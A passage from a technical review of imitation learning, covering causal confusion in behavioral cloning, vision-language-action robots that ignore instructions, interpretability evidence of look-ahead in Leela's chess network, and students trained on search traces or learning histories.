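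Spencer and colleagues also cloned reward-trained teachers from 25 demonstrations per task, training students with and without the previous action as an input. On Mountain Car, the teacher scored −99.6, the ordinary student −107.8 and the student with the extra input −105.4. On the running robot, the two students were again nearly equal. On a two-legged walker, the extra input lowered the average score from 5,349 to 4,451, but results varied too much between runs to be sure of the difference. They say that better optimization and different networks gave reasonable results where earlier papers had reported poor ones from cloning.

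The traffic-light example supports their account of where the shortcut comes from. If the network misread the light in 0.1% of frames instead of 3%, its top choice would follow the light even with the lamp in view. Their remedy would also help in this example. It runs the student in a simulator and gives more weight to records of situations that the student reaches more often than the teacher does. A lit lamp with a green light is rare in the driver's records, but the stuck car is in that situation most of the time, and the driver pulls away in every such record.

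Researchers could tell the explanations apart by giving a flexible student demonstrations that cover every combination of the relevant inputs. If the student still fails, limited data and a limited model can't be the reason. The rising number of stuck cars doesn't rule out limited data, because the extra hours of driving came from the same town and added little variety. Both sides agree that more data would not be enough if the teacher acted on something the student couldn't see.

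Another test is to change the irrelevant input from outside, for example by lighting the lamp by remote control. If the car brakes at once, feedback can't explain that first mistake. Spencer and colleagues could still attribute the mistake to covariate shift, since the input is unusual for the student. I think the two explanations are mostly compatible. A student that relies on the wrong input is prone to mistakes when its inputs shift, whether or not it caused the shift.

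In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) claim to have found a problem that no amount of data can fix. They leave a trained robot model unchanged and add a small network that learns to correct its actions. When a human operator takes over, the small network learns the difference between the operator's action and the one the robot model proposed. If the small network also receives the proposed action, it can cancel that action and learn the operator's whole behavior from scratch. Guo and colleagues prove that learning the correction and learning the whole behavior then have equivalent solutions.

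In a simulated task of placing a thermal pad, the robot model succeeded 57.5% of the time by itself. Corrections from a small network raised this to 95% when the network did not receive the model's proposed action, and lowered it to 40% when it did. A perfect copy of the operator would not be a failure, but a small network can't learn the whole task from a few takeovers, which is close to what Spencer and colleagues would say.

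### Using the teacher's gaze

Human teachers reveal some of what matters to them by where they look. Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded players' eye movements and penalized the student when activity in its image-processing layers didn't match where the player had looked. The student doesn't need gaze data after training.

Averaged over the 15 games, gaze training improved on plain cloning by 13.0% in the normal versions and by 27.1% in the versions with the digit. It didn't undo all the damage in Q\*bert, where the student that saw the digit scored 5,840 with gaze training, well below the 8,646 that plain cloning reached without the digit. In a driving simulator, gaze training improved scores by a little over 8% on both familiar and unfamiliar routes. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say that their method is not designed for the copycat problem, where the misleading information comes from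 the past and not from an irrelevant part of the picture. The method also needs data on where the teacher looks, so it would not work for a student that copies a search program.

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that works for either kind of teacher. The experimenter randomizes the state in which each demonstration begins, then identifies which parts of that state affect the teacher's next few actions. The student sees only the inputs that vary with at least one of those parts. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the method never hides an input the teacher uses, though it may leave some irrelevant ones visible. The method needs no reward and no further questions to the teacher.

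### Robots that ignore their instructions

Some striking recent examples come from vision-language-action models (VLAs), networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text, then train it to copy demonstrations.

If each scene in the demonstrations comes with only one or a few tasks, the student can often work out what to do without reading the instruction. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained without instructions succeeded on 44.6% of trials across 24 household tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that had them.

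Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested three VLAs on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. In one test they removed the instructions, and in another they asked for a different but feasible task in a familiar scene. The table gives the average success rates.

| Model | Usual instruction | No instruction | New instruction: does the new task | New instruction: does the old task |
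|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The high scores on the usual tasks are therefore weak evidence of whether these models follow instructions. In one group of LIBERO tasks, where the scene stays the same and the tasks differ mainly in their instructions, no model succeeded more than about 10% of the time without an instruction. The models also seem to move the arm toward the object from the old task. When Fang and colleagues removed that object from one set of scenes, average success on the new tasks rose from 20% to 40%.

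One remedy computes the robot's action with and without the instruction and exaggerates the difference. The best version raised π0.5's success rate on new tasks from 13.2% to 21.7%.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, kept the instruction the same, swapped the requested object with another one in the scene, and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the six VLAs they tested went almost exclusively to the place where the requested object had been during training, even though a different object was now there. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials. The researchers changed the scene themselves, so this failure doesn't depend on feedback from the robot's own mistakes.

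Zhang and colleagues then kept the scene the same but requested a different object. Three models went to the usual place for the scene's original task, as if the instruction had not changed. The π models mostly went to where the newly requested object had been in training, which suggests they used the instruction as a cue for a familiar location.

This could mean the robot fails to see that the object has moved, like a planner with an out-of-date map. In π0.5, however, the object's name in the instruction still directs the network's attention to the right part of the image. The words can affect the robot's movement either directly or through the processed image.

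The researchers blocked each of these routes in turn, using a stricter count of successes. When the object had been moved, the unmodified model reached it in 29 of 200 trials. It never did so with the route through the image blocked, but succeeded 64 times with the direct route blocked. When the object was in its usual place, blocking the direct route left 199 successes out of 200. So π0.5 had learned both to locate the object and to go to its old place, and it usually went to the old place when the object had moved. In a larger set of trials with moved objects, Zhang and colleagues raised the success rate from 16.6% to 40.8% without further training by strengthening the route through the image and suppressing the direct one.

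### Does a confused student have a goal?

The student in the traffic-light example has no goal in the adaptive sense. It stays stopped at a green light, but the same network would drive through a red light if it were already moving. The rule "repeat the last action" explains both behaviors, whereas a goal of standing still, reaching a destination or driving safely does not.

The robots are harder to classify because their failures can look competent. An arm that skillfully completes the old task after receiving a new instruction could be showing goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal. But most of the arms also returned to the old location after the object had moved, which suggests they had learned where to reach rather than which object to get.

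Students like these usually perform badly once circumstances change, which is evidence that they lack the teacher's goal. This evidence is not conclusive for any one student, because a confusing input can hide an ability that the network has, as it did in π0.5. It also does not show that every student fails this way, since many of the failures come from experiments that deliberately added a misleading input or tested scenes chosen to expose a shortcut, and some students do adapt to new situations. The traffic-light example suggests that the risk is greatest when the real reason for an action is hard to perceive and an easy substitute is nearly always right. By contrast, a student of a chess program would do badly even on the training data if it copied the previous move, because the program changes its move with every position.

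## Whether networks trained on search outputs look ahead internally

A network trained to imitate a chess program can't succeed by repeating the last move, but it could use other shortcuts. Strong players recognize many good moves at a glance, and a network could learn thousands of such patterns without working out what happens next. Researchers have therefore tested whether chess networks look ahead internally, meaning that they compute something about future moves and use it to choose the present one.

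Most of this work has used Leela Chess Zero (Leela for short), an open-source program and the strongest neural chess engine.

### How Leela's network learns from search

Leela combines a network with a tree search, as AlphaGo Zero did. For any position, the network outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a value, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The search explores possible continuations, adding one new position at a time. At each position *s* already in its tree, it follows the move *a* with the highest score on a formula that Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) give in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*:

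$$\text{score}_a = Q_a + \frac{c \, P_a \sqrt{N}}{N_a + 1}$$

*Q_a* is the average value of the positions the search has reached through the move, from −1 for a sure loss to 1 for a sure win. *P_a* is the policy's probability for the move, *N_a* is the number of visits to it so far, *N* is the number of visits to all the moves from that position, and *c* sets how much weight the policy gets.

The search can favor a move that the policy rates as unlikely. Suppose a position has only two moves, a quiet one to which the policy gives 95% and a sacrifice to which it gives 5%. The quiet move leads to equal positions (Q = 0), and the sacrifice nearly always wins (Q = 0.9). Let *c* be 2, and let Q be 0 for untried moves. The first 19 or so visits all go to the quiet move. Then the search tries the sacrifice, and most later visits go to it because its Q is higher. After 800 visits, about 740 have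 gone to the sacrifice.

Leela produces its training games by playing against itself with this search. Training then adjusts the policy to match the share of visits that each move received:

$$L = -\sum_a \frac{N_a}{N}\,\log \pi_{\text{student}}(a \mid s)$$

This is the behavioral cloning loss, averaged over the search's visits instead of computed for a single recorded move. In the example, the target for the sacrifice is about 93%. The old policy has a loss of 2.8 on this position, and the lowest possible loss is 0.26.

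The student copies a search, but an earlier version of the student guided that search. The improved network guides new searches, and the outputs of those searches train the next network. Leela's skill comes from this loop of search and imitation, not from cloning a finished teacher once. Game results also affect the network more directly than in plain cloning. The value output learns to predict the result of each game, and it shares most of its layers with the policy, so the policy may use features that the network learned from results.

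The network used in most of these studies is closer to an ordinary clone. It learned from records of searches guided by an earlier Leela network, according to *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024).

### Traces of future moves

Jenner and colleagues studied this network without its search, so it had to choose each move in a single pass through 15 layers. The network is a transformer that keeps a separate list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. Researchers can therefore test which squares matter to a decision.

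"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, each with a single winning first move. It excluded puzzles that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, because simple heuristics might be enough for those. It also excluded puzzles that the full network got wrong, because the network might have been looking ahead along another line that couldn't be identified. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

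In one chess position, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a separate move, so the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

To test this, they used **activation patching**. They ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered board, for example with one piece moved or removed. Then they copied the activations for one square at one layer from the altered run into the original run, and measured how much less likely the network became to choose the right move. They selected alterations that strongly affected the full network but hardly affected the weaker one, so that the test would detect what the full network does better.

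In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The comparison was the square with the largest effect in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. Patching that square reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would lower 50% to 37%.

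The next experiment examined attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions, here squares. One head, the twelfth in layer 12 (L12H12), often moves information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Each head has 4,096 attention entries, one for every ordered pair of squares, and the entry for this pair was the largest in L12H12 in 29.8% of puzzles. Setting that entry to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 entries to zero together had a much smaller effect.

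Other heads attend to the squares a particular type of piece could move to. Jenner and colleagues found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In puzzles with solutions longer than three moves, the researchers blocked information from leaving the third move's square only in the heads for the type of piece due to land there. This reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to use these heads to compute what the piece could do from its future square.

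Finally, they trained a **probe**, a small classifier that tries to read a specific piece of information from a network's activations. Write *h_y* for the activations of square *y*, and *t₁* and *t₃* for the squares where the first and third moves land. The probe's prediction is

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\!\left(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V h_{t_1} + c\right)$$

where training sets the matrices *U* and *V* and the number *c*. The probe found the third move's square in 92% of puzzles. An identical probe trained on a network with random weights managed only 15%, so the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself. By itself, a probe shows only that the information is present. The patching and attention experiments are what show that the network uses it.

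These results come from positions chosen because they are difficult and the network solves them, so the 92% is not evidence about ordinary play. The selection also favored sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece there, compared with 47% in the original collection. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the two squares differed.

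A skeptic could say that the network recognizes a familiar mating pattern involving both g6 and h4 without working through the moves in order. This has some support, because patching the square of the second move, the opponent's reply, had little effect of its own, and that move should matter if the network stepped through the game move by move. Jenner and colleagues suggest this may be because the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles. They did not test whether the network compares different lines of play, which they would call search.

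### Longer lines and alternative moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) examined longer and alternative lines in the same network. In most groups of puzzles with five-move solutions, patching the fifth move's square affected the network's choice of first move. The effect was strong when the opponent's fourth move captured on the square where the third move had landed and the fifth move went to a new square. Patching had barely any effect when the fifth move landed on the square the opponent had just moved to.

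For seven-move solutions, a probe could still find the last move's square, but only slightly more often than chance. Cruz also counts each player's turn separately, so the seventh move is the solving player's fourth. This depth seems to be near the limit of what the network can do in one pass.

Some of the mechanism is general. Head L12H12 responds to a particular arrangement of squares whether it occurs in moves one to three or moves three to five. A network that had memorized separate rules for each depth would not be expected to use the same head for both. But much of the mechanism is specialized. L12H12 matters most when the line ends in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, is more active when it doesn't. In three-move puzzles where every move lands on a different square, no single head mattered much.

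To test whether the network considers alternatives, Cruz collected 609 puzzles in which it chose each of two good first moves about half the time. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. We would expect this if the network compares where each first move leads. Of all the work on Leela, this result comes closest to showing an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, which requires comparing possible plans.

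However, the comparison involved only two lines of three moves each. A network could pass the same test by scoring how much each line resembled a winning pattern and choosing the line with the higher score. Cruz says that these methods can't definitively separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching, and suggests testing the network on positions that were not in the training data or under slightly different rules.

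### Winning moves that the network discards

Even if a network looks ahead, it may not act on what it finds. Sandmann and colleagues studied this with the logit lens, a method that shows what a network would output if it stopped early. They passed the activations after each layer to the policy output, leaving out everything the later layers would have added.

This gives a playable chess policy for every layer. In a tournament between these policies, the one taken before the first layer had a rating of 351. The rating was 1,117 three layers before the end, 1,670 one layer before the end, and 2,268 for the full network. The last few layers therefore add about half of the playing strength.

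They sometimes discard the right answer, though. In one puzzle, Black can force checkmate by sacrificing the queen. One layer before the end, the network gives the sacrifice a probability of 57%, but in the final output this drops to 36.0%, just behind a pawn move at 36.1%. According to Stockfish, another leading chess program, Black is losing after the pawn move.

Sandmann and colleagues call these positions forgotten puzzles. They used nearly the same selection criteria as Jenner and colleagues, but kept positions where the correct move was the top choice after some middle layer but not in the final output. They also required the full network to find the rest of the winning line once the first move had been made. This gave 8,648 positions.

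The network still appears to look ahead in these puzzles, which it failed to solve. The third move's square still had an unusually large effect, and a probe could find that square in up to 79% of them, compared with 90% of the puzzles the network solved. Setting the L12H12 entry to zero again reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles.

How much the middle layers depended on look-ahead is less clear. The researchers took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first one layer before the end. Cutting the L12H12 entry displaced the correct move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the other entries in that head. Also cutting the matching entry in a second head raised the figure to 44.4%. These are minimum estimates, because the information may also travel by other routes, but pattern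 recognition may still have found many of the forgotten solutions.

The network mostly replaced the solutions with safe moves. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues measured this preference with formulas from an older version of Stockfish that score features such as king safety. For each layer, they calculated how much its preferred moves would change each score. The early and middle layers favored attacking moves, and the late layers increasingly favored safe ones.

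They then steered the network by adding a fixed adjustment to its activations one layer before the end, which reduced the influence of the opponent's threats on its output. They chose the strength of the adjustment on a separate set of 10,000 puzzles. The adjustment recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the problem, and adjustments in random directions helped much less. But steering probably does more than uncover solutions that the network had already found. In the set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. Puzzle solutions often involve sacrifices, so a more aggressive network would score better even if its calculations had not improved. With steering, the network solved 519 new puzzles but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

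On the forgotten puzzles, the student failed to match a training target that was almost always right. Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on each puzzle to check whether it also favored safe moves, in which case the student would have been accurately copying a flawed teacher. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the winning move, and that move had the most visits in 99.4% of puzzles.

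These exact positions were probably absent from the training games. If they had been included, the network's output one layer before the end would have had a lower loss than its final output in 77.5% of the forgotten puzzles. On puzzles that the network solves, the final output almost always had the lower loss. So the last layer may apply a preference that reduces the loss in most positions but overrides a correct calculation in a few unusual ones. Someone who saw only the final moves might conclude that the network never found the winning line.

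### Copying Stockfish

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) set up a simpler case, with a fixed teacher and no loop, in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They built a dataset called ChessBench from about 530 million positions in 10 million games between people on Lichess. Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in each position, which produced 15.3 billion scores and would have taken a single machine about 8,864 days.

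The researchers trained transformers to predict one of three things:

- **Action values.** The network predicts the chance of winning after a given move. To play, the program asks for this number for every legal move and chooses the highest.
- **State values.** The network predicts the chance of winning from a given position. To play, the program tries every legal move and chooses the one that leaves the opponent worst off.
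- **The best move.** The network sees a position and predicts Stockfish's top move. This is behavioral cloning.

The best-known results come from a 270-million-parameter chess network that predicts action values. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess. It could not have played this well by memorization, because new games quickly reach positions that are not in the training data. Only 1.33% of the starting positions in the test puzzles had appeared in training.

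The student still did not match its teacher. In a tournament between chess programs, the student was rated 2,299 and Stockfish 2,711. By the standard Elo formula, Stockfish would score about 91% against the student. The student failed 4.6% of 10,000 puzzles, while Stockfish failed 0.2%. Expert players who reviewed the student's games found that most of its losses to other programs each came from a single tactical blunder, a kind of mistake that search is good at preventing.

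But this student learned from Stockfish's scores for every move, good and bad, so it is not a behavioral clone. Ruoss and colleagues also trained smaller, 9-million-parameter networks on each of the three targets to compare them directly. The first three columns of numbers show results from training on the same 1 million games, which yield far more action values than positions. The last column shows results from 40 million examples of each kind. Ratings are relative to the behavioral clone.

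| What the network predicts | Puzzles solved | Chooses Stockfish's top move | Rating, same games | Rating, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action values | 83.3% | 63.0% | +492 | +252 |
| State values | 77.5% | 58.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Best move (behavioral cloning) | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |

The clone was clearly the weakest player, even when trained on the same amount of data. Yet it chose Stockfish's top move almost as often as the state-value network did. It lagged much further behind on puzzles, where one wrong move fails the puzzle and the right move is often hard to find.

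Ruoss and colleagues think the clone did worse mainly because its data contained less information. A record of the top move does not show whether the second-best move was nearly as good or far worse. They suspect that training on the teacher's full distribution over moves would close most of the gap. Leela's visit counts provide such a distribution, which may help explain why its policy network plays so well. In the same tournament, Leela's policy without search was rated 2,292, about the same as the largest ChessBench student, but the two differ in many other ways that make a direct comparison difficult.

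The ChessBench data also omitted how far away a checkmate was. Ruoss and colleagues recorded every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, whether it was three moves away or ten, so nothing in the action-value student's training data favored the quicker one. The student could learn to recognize winning positions very well and still fail to finish the game. In completely winning positions, it sometimes switched between different ways to win without completing any of them, which could lead to a draw or even a loss. To fix this, the researchers used Stockfish to choose among the top moves when all of them looked certain to win. The clone's data had a similar flaw, because when several moves tied for the best score, one was arbitrarily labeled the "best move".

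Much of the students' skill also seems to have depended on familiar positions. The 9-million-parameter version of the main model had a rating of 2,054 at ordinary chess but only 1,539 at Fischer random chess, which has the same rules but shuffles the starting order of the pieces on the back row. Both ratings came mostly from games against other programs. Players have separate ratings for the two games, so the exact difference may not mean much, but about 500 points is a large drop.

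Ruoss and colleagues did not look inside their networks, so their results don't show whether the students look ahead. But in one relevant experiment, they varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed, because a deeper network has room for more steps of calculation. Networks with 2, 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 54.7%, 79.5%, 81.3% and 79.5% of the puzzles. Some depth clearly helps, but if the networks had used each extra layer to look further ahead, the improvement would probably have continued past 16 layers.

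### Planning learned from rewards alone

The clearest evidence of internal planning comes from networks that weren't trained on a planner's moves. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares in a small maze but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a Sokoban agent that learned from rewards over 250 million steps, with no search program and no built-in model of the game. By their criteria, the agent plans if it forms plans and evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and if those plans influence its actions.

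They trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. The probes used only the activations for that square, and they did far better than probes that used the board. The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In one case, the agent started with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When they changed the plan inside the network, the agent's behavior changed to match.

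Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism for a similar network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network stores 96 numbers for each square, one per channel, and they identified 59 of the channels as path channels. A high number in a path channel can mean, for example, that a box on that square will later move right. When they erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the network's success rate dropped by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%.

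The network's weights extend a path one square at a time, usually in a straight line. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative numbers spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it. If two routes conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but after the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, it solved a level on a 40-by-40 board.

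This network builds possible plans, drops the ones that fail and chooses among the rest, so it comes much closer to Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer than anything yet found in Leela. It learned to do this from rewards alone, so a student's look-ahead need not come from its teacher. A task that requires planning may produce planning whether the network is trained by reward or by imitation.

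The network's design probably matters too. The Sokoban network runs its three layers three times before every move and carries its activations over to the next move, so it can continue computing the same plan. It solves 4.7% more puzzles when given extra computation before its first move. Leela's network runs once per move and keeps no activations between moves. To separate the effects of training and design, researchers could train a network with the Sokoban network's design to copy the moves of a Sokoban-solving program, then check whether it develops path channels.

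### What kind of look-ahead this is

In difficult tactical positions, Leela's network uses information about future moves, clearly for the third move and more weakly for the fifth and seventh. A table of memorized moves would not produce these results, so they are evidence that a copy of a search program can learn more than reactions to the current position.

However, the network does not contain anything equivalent to the search that trained it, which typically visits about 800 positions before choosing a move. By definition, the network alone solves none of the forgotten puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues let it search 8 positions, it solved 53.7% of them, and with 128 positions it solved 92.0%. If the network were already running a comparable search internally, a few extra positions would not have helped so much.

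It also does not consistently choose the move that maximizes its own estimate of its winning chances. Sandmann and colleagues compared the network's value output after the winning move with its value output after the move it preferred. The output was higher after the winning move in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. In the puzzle with the queen sacrifice, the network gave Black an 8% chance of winning before the sacrifice and 99% afterward. The policy therefore passes over moves that the same network rates as winning once they are played. Look-ahead influences its choice, but so do habits such as a preference for safe moves.

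None of these experiments found a goal that extends beyond the game, and there was little reason to expect one. The network's inputs describe chess positions and its outputs are chess moves, so its training gave it nothing else to plan about. Even within the game, we can't tell whether the look-ahead aims at checkmate or at whatever the search tended to visit, because the two almost always agree. Changing the rules so that checkmate loses, as in Shah's tic-tac-toe example, would not settle the question, because the network has no input that describes the rules and would keep playing for checkmate either way.

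## Copying a teacher's search steps or its learning

The students so far mostly saw their teachers' actions, not how the teachers chose them. A chess program may compare hundreds of continuations, but the record contains only the move it chose, or at most how often its search visited each candidate move. A teacher that runs on a computer can also log its search, including the routes it tried and abandoned. If the teacher learns, it can log every attempt it made before it became competent. A student trained on these logs still minimizes the behavioral cloning loss, but the behavior it imitates now includes the teacher's search or learning.

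### Procedure cloning

In *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) copied a teacher that solves mazes by breadth-first search. The search spreads outward from the player's square one step at a time and records the move that led to each new square. When it reaches the goal, it traces the route back to find the first move. The researchers saved snapshots of the map as the search progressed.

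Write x₀ for the maze, x₁ to x_L for the snapshots and *a* for the move. For each record, the student minimizes

$$L = -\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\log p(x_\ell \mid x_{\ell-1}) \;-\; \log p(a \mid x_L)$$

The last term is the ordinary cloning loss, except that the student chooses its move from the final snapshot instead of directly from the maze. In this experiment the final snapshot contains the move and a program reads it off, so the student can't write out a search and then make a move that doesn't match it.

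In a new maze, the same small network runs repeatedly, turning each snapshot into the next. A larger maze takes more runs, so the network's fixed number of layers no longer limits how far it can search.

The researchers trained on at most 40 mazes and tested on 10 new ones. They report 100% success for procedure cloning in new mazes. In 32-by-32 mazes, ordinary clones succeeded in close to 100% of the training mazes but in none of the new ones. Procedure cloning does better partly because its records contain more information. A move is one choice out of four, while each snapshot of a 32-by-32 maze labels 1,024 squares.

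Another student had to predict the snapshots as a side task, without using them to choose its move. The side task helped in 16-by-16 mazes but not in the larger ones, so more information is not the whole explanation.

The gains were smaller in a task where two robot arms sweep a pile of particles into bowls. The teacher's script worked out a target point, either the center of the pile or a bowl, from exact positions that the student couldn't see. The student learned to predict this point from the camera image and then move. It got 83.9% of the particles into the bowls, compared with 78.2% for the best previous method. The script did no searching, so the student copied only a useful intermediate step.

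The maze student explores possible routes until one reaches the goal, so it comes close to being an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. But search records would not be enough to tell what goal a student has. In the coin example, the coin always lies at the right-hand end of the player's row, so a search for the coin and a search for the end of the row visit the same squares in the same order. Logs of the teacher's search would be evidence against the "go right" rule, which does no search, but the planner aimed at the end of the row would still have zero loss.

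### Searches written as text

A language model can copy a search if someone writes it out as a sequence of tokens. Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) did this in *Beyond A\** with A\*, a search algorithm that always explores the square with the lowest sum of steps taken so far and estimated steps remaining. A line in the trace might record that the search has added square (0, 1) to its list, one step from the start and an estimated two steps from the goal. The plan follows the trace.

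Some students trained on the trace and the plan, and others on the plan alone. With enough data, the best trace-trained students reproduced the entire output, which was thousands of tokens long, without error in more than 90% of new mazes. For a 2,000-token output, that requires an error rate of about one token in 19,000. The plan-only students had to write about a tenth as much but did significantly worse, especially with 100,000 training examples or fewer.

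Lehnert and colleagues then had a student write several searches for each training puzzle and kept those that found an optimal plan in fewer tokens than the original trace. Further training on these shorter searches produced Searchformer, which found optimal solutions to 93.7% of new Sokoban puzzles, with up to 26.8% fewer search steps than the A\* program. The team says Searchformer no longer imitates A\*. Its improvement came from selecting searches by their results, which ordinary cloning doesn't do.

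A model can learn more from copying searches, including failed ones, than from copying only correct solutions. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Stream of Search (SoS)* with the game Countdown, where a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Each problem has 1,152 possible sequences of three steps. They used twelve simple search strategies to generate 500,000 written searches, about 57% of which found a solution. A model trained on these searches solved 51.27% of new problems, while a model trained on 500,000 correct solutions with no searching solved 25.73%.

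The comparison favors the searching model in one respect. It could try many combinations in one answer, which counted as correct if a solution appeared anywhere in it. With three independent attempts, the other model would find a solution 59% of the time. Its attempts wouldn't be independent, but some of the searching model's advantage probably comes from having more chances. The searching model did learn when to abandon a line and when to stop, and it didn't simply adopt one teacher's method. The overlap between the positions it visited and those each strategy visited ranged from 0.27 to 0.57, where 1 means identical.

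Copying alone left this student slightly less accurate than the average of its teachers. The researchers then trained it further, either on its own successes or with a reward for correct answers. The improved models solved 36% of the previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the twelve strategies could solve.

A follow-up, *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), gave the model part of an optimal solution as a hint and let it continue the search from there. Longer hints led to many more correct searches. However, the model assigned those searches lower probability, so training on them might change its weights enough to damage its ability to search.

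### A plan that next-token training misses

Students trained only on the answer may fail to learn even a very simple plan. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, showed this with graphs in which several separate paths lead out from one starting point. The model is given the start, the goal and a shuffled list of connections, and has to write the path from start to goal.

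Suppose the start is 7, the goal is 4, and the connections are

9→4, 7→5, 2→9, 5→1, 7→2, 1→8

The answer is 7, 2, 9, 4. The easy way to find it is to work backward: 9 leads to 4, 2 leads to 9, and 7 leads to 2.

In standard training, called teacher forcing, the model predicts each number from the correct numbers before it, even if it would have written different ones. Given 7 and 2, the model can find the next number by looking up the connection that starts with 2, and the one after that with another lookup. Only the first step, from 7 to either 2 or 5, requires planning.

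Bachmann and Nagarajan call the lookup rule a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues. Once the model has learned this rule, it learns nothing more about planning from the later numbers. It has to learn the whole backward search from its errors on the first number, and a search with one faulty step does no better than guessing. With 10 candidate operations for each of five steps, there are 100,000 combinations to try.

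Transformers and Mamba, another type of network, failed in this way. They fitted 200,000 training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they picked the right path about as often as random guessing would. Here too, success on the easy choices hides failure on the hard one, which is the first point. With five paths of four points each, a student that guesses the first point and looks up the rest gets 80% of the points right when it is given the correct earlier ones, but only 20% of whole paths right.

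This differs from the more familiar problem of small errors accumulating. A model with a 1% error rate per token makes at least one mistake in 87% of 200-token answers, but it may still have learned a good plan that a program could recover by checking the model's work and backtracking. In the path task, the model hasn't learned such a plan. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) connects the two problems by noting that a wrong first step can cause further errors when the model continues from its own output.

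Bachmann and Nagarajan tested their explanation by removing each part of the problem in turn. When the model had to write the path backward from the goal, every step became a lookup, and even models trained from scratch learned the task. They also hid the correct answer from the model's input, so it had to predict the whole path from the graph. This worked on some of the easier graphs, where the model learned the last points first, but in most cases the model couldn't fit even the training data.

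*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also reports that this method did not work consistently. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) instead trained models to fill in hidden tokens from whatever remained visible on either side, and these models solved the path task reliably.

The small transformers that Cohen, Gromov and colleagues trained to copy shortest routes also learned by predicting the next token, and they succeeded on new graphs. The failure on the path tasks is therefore not a general proof that next-token training can't teach planning. Small random graphs contain many routes of only one or two steps, so those students could probably learn to look a short way ahead before they needed to look further. In each path task, every example required the same hard choice, and there were no easier examples to start from.

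Writing out the search steps also removes the difficulty. If the teacher's record had included "4 comes from 9, 9 comes from 2, 2 comes from 7" before the answer, the student could have produced every token with a lookup. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that intermediate steps can make such tasks learnable, and say their result concerns answers whose first token depends on reasoning that the record leaves out. They suspect, but did not test, that novels pose the same problem, because an author may need to settle on a backstory before writing the conflict, even though the conflict comes first in the text.

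### Copying a learner

A search trace shows how a teacher reached one decision. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, recorded how teachers improved over many episodes. They ran a reinforcement learning algorithm separately on thousands of tasks and saved everything from the first random moves to skilled play. Then they trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it:

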